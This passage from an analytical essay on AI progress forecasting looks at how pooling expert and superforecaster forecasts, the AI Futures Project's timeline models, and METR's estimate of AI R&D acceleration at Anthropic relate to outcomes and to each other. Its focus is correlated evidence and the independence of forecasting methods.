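On FrontierMath, bracketing helps explain the result. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was roughly 30% too low, and the median from after it was roughly 10% too high. Pooled, the forecasts came within a point of the outcome. Pooling worked like a combination of methods, though nobody designed it as one, because the first group was extending the old trend and the second was reacting to a sudden jump.

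LEAP's experts answered the same question half a year later, with more information, but their median of 31% was further off than AI Digest's. The starting figure may again be part of the reason. AI Digest showed participants OpenAI's score for o3, while LEAP showed its panel the 19% that Epoch AI had measured under stricter conditions. Averaging the two medians gives 35.5%, which is less accurate than the AI Digest median alone.

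An outdated figure also explains some of the twofold miss on revenue. The $4.7 billion baseline relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline and removed some 40% of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than nearly anyone expected. Cotra, who came third in the survey, was also somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

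### How often the outcome fell between the forecasts

On the LEAP questions above, the groups' forecasts almost never bracketed the outcome. For FrontierMath, the programming test and work hours, every group with a reported median was too low. On the time horizon, the May 2026 figure of 3.1 hours fell between the public's median of 3.0 and the experts' 3.4, but the question concerns the end of the year, and Todd's six hours would be above all three medians. On the Millennium Prize problem, every group gave a low probability to something that happened.

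Pairs of individual experts did a little better. On each of the two questions that closed in 2025, at least three-quarters of the experts forecast too low, so two experts chosen at random would have bracketed the outcome at most 37.5% of the time.

The groups are also becoming more alike. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. On the eight-hour time horizon, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do, the reverse of the pattern in the 2022 tournament. Averaging the two groups will therefore improve forecasts even less than before,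 and a correction that assumes superforecasters always expect slower progress would now adjust forecasts in the wrong direction.

Most forecasts that overestimated progress came from other sources. Todd found that company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18. The fast scenario *AI 2027* was also somewhat too early overall. Lifland and colleagues estimate that events moved at about 70% to 90% of its pace. Company leaders benefit from sounding confident, and it is easy to remember only the predictions that came close. Elon Musk, for example, thought in December 2024 that AI might surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Still, a forecaster who wanted to offset the panel's errors would have found these sources more useful than a second panel.

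A recent trend line may serve the same purpose with fewer conflicts of interest. For the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, the experts' median is 3.4 hours and the faster trend gives 7.9, so their average is about 5.7. If the horizon turns out to be six hours, Todd's figure, the experts' median will be 2.6 hours too low, the trend line 1.9 hours too high, and the average about 20 minutes too low.

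## The AI Futures Project: several models, one forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has been publicly combining trend lines, models and judgement since April 2025. It publishes the date each method gives and its members' overall views, so outsiders can judge how much the agreement between its methods means.

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which AI companies fully automate programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. *AI 2027* drew on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, where Daniel Kokotajlo used to work. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later because their distributions had a long tail of late dates.

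### The April 2025 forecast

In a supporting forecast, the group estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The first of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend to the length of task at which an AI could take over that work. This method allowed for both steady doubling and accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

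The second method started from RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research. The group estimated when AI would reach the top of that test, then added the time needed to close the gaps between the test and real work, such as handling large bodies of code and working without ready-made feedback. Unlike averaging forecasts, adding estimates accumulates their errors. If the estimates for six gaps are each typically off by 4 months, their total is typically off by about 10 months when the errors are independent and by 24 months when they are all in the same direction.

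Each forecaster then made an overall judgement. The model's date was December 2028, but Eli Lifland, one of its designers, chose a median of 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

The main published criticism came from a blogger who writes as titotal, and much of it concerned the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months, which is always less than 10T. With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, wherever it starts.

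Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from one hour, steady doubling takes 37 months to get there and the accelerating curve takes 27. Starting from one minute, they take 66 and 38 months. A starting horizon sixty times shorter therefore delays the steady forecast by about two and a half years but the accelerating one by less than a year. The shape of the curve was a judgement, and it could affect the forecast more than the abilities METR had measured.

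The group accepted several of titotal's points and paid a $500 bounty for them. It agreed that a graph it had circulated did not represent the model's typical path, and it dropped one of its arguments for the accelerating curve. It also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the second method, because the dates for reaching the top of that test were inconsistent with the time-horizon forecast. The two methods had given fairly similar final dates but disagreed about the steps before them.

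### A slower model, and grades for the scenario

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model tracks effective computation and uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much an "automated coder" would need. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the model, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

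The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the April model's, largely because it included a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. Its designers warned against trusting it completely, since only some of its parameters came from data and the rest were intuitive guesses.

They continued to adjust the model's output by hand. In August 2026 Lifland moved the dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%.

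Another method was to compare the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) did this and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
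| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best SWE-bench score was already 72% when the group made its prediction, so it rose by only a fifth of the expected amount. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the wrongly drawn curve the group had published. The grade for that measure therefore depends mostly on which curve counts as the prediction.

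The overall grade also depends on the method of combining the measures. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse guide. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

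By July 2026 the estimated pace had risen to about 75%. Some of the rise may come from a change in what the group counted, because its August update left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result.

### Three methods agree in August

Forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Among other changes, Kokotajlo lowered his estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4, and of the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

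A rough calculation separates the effect of new measurements from that of judgement. The best 80% horizon in April 2026 was about 1.5 hours. If it doubled every 5.5 months, it would reach three working years in about 66 months. Doubling every four months cuts this to 48 months, and also lowering the requirement cuts it to 42. New measurements therefore explain most of the change, but about a quarter came from a judgement prompted by an impressive new model.

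In August the group added two more methods for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. One is based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Each member weighted the three methods, and the model combined their forecasts in a linear pool, a weighted average of probability distributions.

The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Reaching 20 would take 13 months from an uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff that April. It would take almost four years from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value.

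All three methods gave nearly the same date with Kokotajlo's inputs, and the AI Futures Project treated this as some reason for more confidence. Kokotajlo chose the inputs without working out the resulting dates, which is a useful precaution, but he still chose them for all three methods, including the uplift, time horizon or revenue that would correspond to an automated coder. Someone who already expects an automated coder by 2028 will probably find values that lead to that date plausible. The group acknowledged that it might have favoured its existing views without noticing, and that Lifland had seen results from a simpler uplift model before settling the uplift inputs.

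### From METR's estimate to a date

Less than three months later, the group thought the dates in its August forecasts were too late. The main reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

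Both figures are uncertain. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

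In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That figure fits 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or 1.74. They then used several approaches to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

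| Approach | Date | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate, the group's model |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress, a simplified version of the model |
| Growth in uplift per point of general ability | July or December 2027 | METR's estimate; for December, also staff reports |
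| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own figures |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumption that software gains alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Growth in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. General ability, in the third row, is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The July date in that row comes from assuming AI contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier, so the whole speed-up is new. The December date comes from accepting the staff's reports about the past instead.

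The first row gives the earliest date partly because the model includes feedback from automation, while most of the simpler methods only extend a trend. Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only runs that had both a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 and a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. This gave later dates, because many of the runs selected on the November figure alone were growing even faster.

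The group's members reached their overall forecast by judgement, considering these results along with other evidence. All of them concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's estimate influenced them more than anything else. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

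This also casts doubt on the earlier corrections. The December 2025 model moved dates later largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation, and METR has now estimated that speed-up to be large. As recently as August, Lifland thought 2030 was a better estimate for a superhuman coder than the original model's December 2028. If a superhuman researcher does arrive in 2027, the original model's estimate will have been closer than Lifland's.

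### A result the model had nearly ruled out

The chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model distribution, which was less than three months old. So the filtered forecast of February 2027 comes from a small minority of the model's runs, whose settings the group had recently considered unlikely.

Either the model was badly wrong, METR's estimate of 1.7 is too high, or both are partly true. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats that number as nearly exact, but a forecaster could treat it as a noisy measurement and combine it with the model's earlier forecast. Suppose the model's central estimate for November had been 1.2, with a 4% chance of at least 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If that is an 80% interval, weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a speed-up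 of about 1.4. This gives the model more weight than its designers now would, but in this example, ignoring the earlier forecast raises the estimate from about 1.4 to 1.7.

The date depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. Suppose the part above 1 grows exponentially from the May figure of 1.2. Reaching 1.7 by November implies a doubling time of 3.3 months, and the speed-up passes 5 in July 2027. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for total acceleration is right, the AI-driven part is about 1.3, the doubling time is 9.5 months, and the speed-up passes 5 in late 2029. METR's evidence isn't enough to tell which figure is right, but the choice moves the date by more than two years. It would also shift the forecasts of every method that starts from METR's estimate in the same direction.

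*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a specific reason to expect the lower figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, companies have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. According to one published model, doubling the growth rate of that computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's contribution stayed the same. If Anthropic did this, AI and everything else would account for only a factor of about 1.6 in METR's doubling.

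### How many independent lines are left

The six approaches provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. Three start from METR's estimate or the recent acceleration it describes, and two start from Anthropic's own figures or its staff's reports. The sixth, Davidson's model, predicts fast progress only if software improvements can keep accelerating without much more hardware, which is one of the main points in dispute.

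The methods also share a structure. The research-taste line is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the group used the filtered model to judge which settings for that line were plausible. Their dates differ by five to seven months, mainly because one includes further automation and starts from a higher level of research taste. An error in how both relate research taste to progress would affect both dates.

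METR's estimate and Anthropic's reports also overlap, because METR relied largely on data from inside Anthropic, and any bias in that data could affect both. METR did form its own view of the data, so it could correct mistakes in Anthropic's interpretation. In April 2026 Anthropic had said that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

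The staff reports are especially weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's own 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do, so the staff may not misjudge its effect as badly.

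By October 2026, the reported uplift in informal polls at Anthropic was 12. Tadepalli calculates that even an uplift of 7 would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers directly about such trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of a model about a year old. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3, at which AI would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

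Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the uplift from AI using code output instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with coding, a standard production function gives an uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa preferred 2.5 because new code might be worth less than old code.

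Progress also depends on computing power, so Kwa used an estimate that overall speed rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' uplift. An uplift of 2.5 then makes progress about 1.65 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR. Although the methods differ, their agreement is limited confirmation, because the code count also comes from Anthropic and the time share and exponent are rough estimates. Correcting for wordier code would lower the uplift to about 2 and the overall speed-up to about 1.5.

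Leaving out one input at a time, as the climate researchers did, shows how much the forecast depends on a few sources. Without METR's estimate, the main results are late 2027 and mid-2028, both from Anthropic's own reports. Without the staff reports, the early dates remain, but they all depend on METR's number. Without any evidence from Anthropic, the group would be close to its August forecast. The six approaches therefore amount to between one and two independent lines of evidence. If their errors had an average correlation of 0.5, the formula in the first section would give 1.7.

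Averaging in two steps, as PollyVote does, barely changes the date. The six approaches average to September 2027 if we use the midpoints of the vaguer dates. The average moves to about the start of November if we first average within the three approaches that start from the acceleration and within the two that start from Anthropic's reports, then across the groups. The overlap between approaches mainly affects how confident we should be that the true date is close to either average.

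Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models, so their results don't depend on any company's internal records. They found that skills relevant to AI research are improving fast. But these skills are also becoming harder to measure, and they don't by themselves show how much faster a laboratory is working. OpenAI's survey suggests a much smaller speed-up. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's public models had recently caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be surprising if better internal AI were widening those two companies' lead.

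The group's grading of its own scenario is another partly separate line of evidence, because it uses public benchmarks, revenue and company valuations. In July it showed progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and colleagues now put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, although the same measure was behind in February. A change that large within nine months could reflect a real surge or a new way of estimating the speed-up, and it is hard to tell which from one company's redacted data.

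### Surveys, markets and models that move together

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026 by RAND Corporation researchers, makes a broader argument from agreement between methods. It notes that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argues that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". It also says that all the methods share significant limitations.

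There is a good case for their view, because a survey of thousands of researchers, a market and a calculation about hardware can go wrong in very different ways. An odd question might explain a shift in one survey, but not one in a model of computing costs. The shift also appears across several definitions, including both main milestones in the AI Impacts surveys. RAND's researchers sensibly rely on the direction of these changes rather than their size, which depends heavily on wording.

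Reading the same news doesn't make forecasters wrong either. If the news is accurate, they should all respond to it. Later events support this defence. Forecasters had already moved their dates earlier, but Todd found that most still expected too little progress over the next 18 months, which means they had reacted too weakly to the shared evidence.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the methods are independent. Suppose three methods each produce a forecast, and each forecast has an 80% chance of moving earlier if powerful AI is closer than people thought, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the probability that it is closer starts at 50%, three independent moves raise it to 89%. If all three forecasts moved because of the same product launch, they count as one observation, and the probability rises only to 67%.

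Much of the record fits the second description. The survey dates moved earlier mostly after ChatGPT appeared. Forecasters on Metaculus read the surveys and the compute-based models, and the designers of those models change their settings when a new system impresses them, as Kokotajlo did in April 2026. By contrast, Laplace's rule, which ignores news and counts only the years without success, gives a slightly lower yearly chance of transformative AI than it did in 2020. The rule is crude, and its estimate would keep falling until the year of success. But it shows that the methods RAND lists produce similar forecasts partly because people adjust all of them in response to the same recent events.

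The reaction to METR's investigation shows the process within a single month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects changed forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others. A survey in late November would probably have found many informed people moving their forecasts earlier at the same time, largely because of one report about one company. Mowshowitz complains that the report should not have changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

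RAND's researchers recommend tracking many imperfect signals together, and regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in ability. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. It is hard to follow both recommendations at present, because AI companies hold the best data on automation and can decide how much of it outsiders may publish. Comparable measurements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would improve the November forecast more than a seventh way of extrapolating from Anthropic's measurements.
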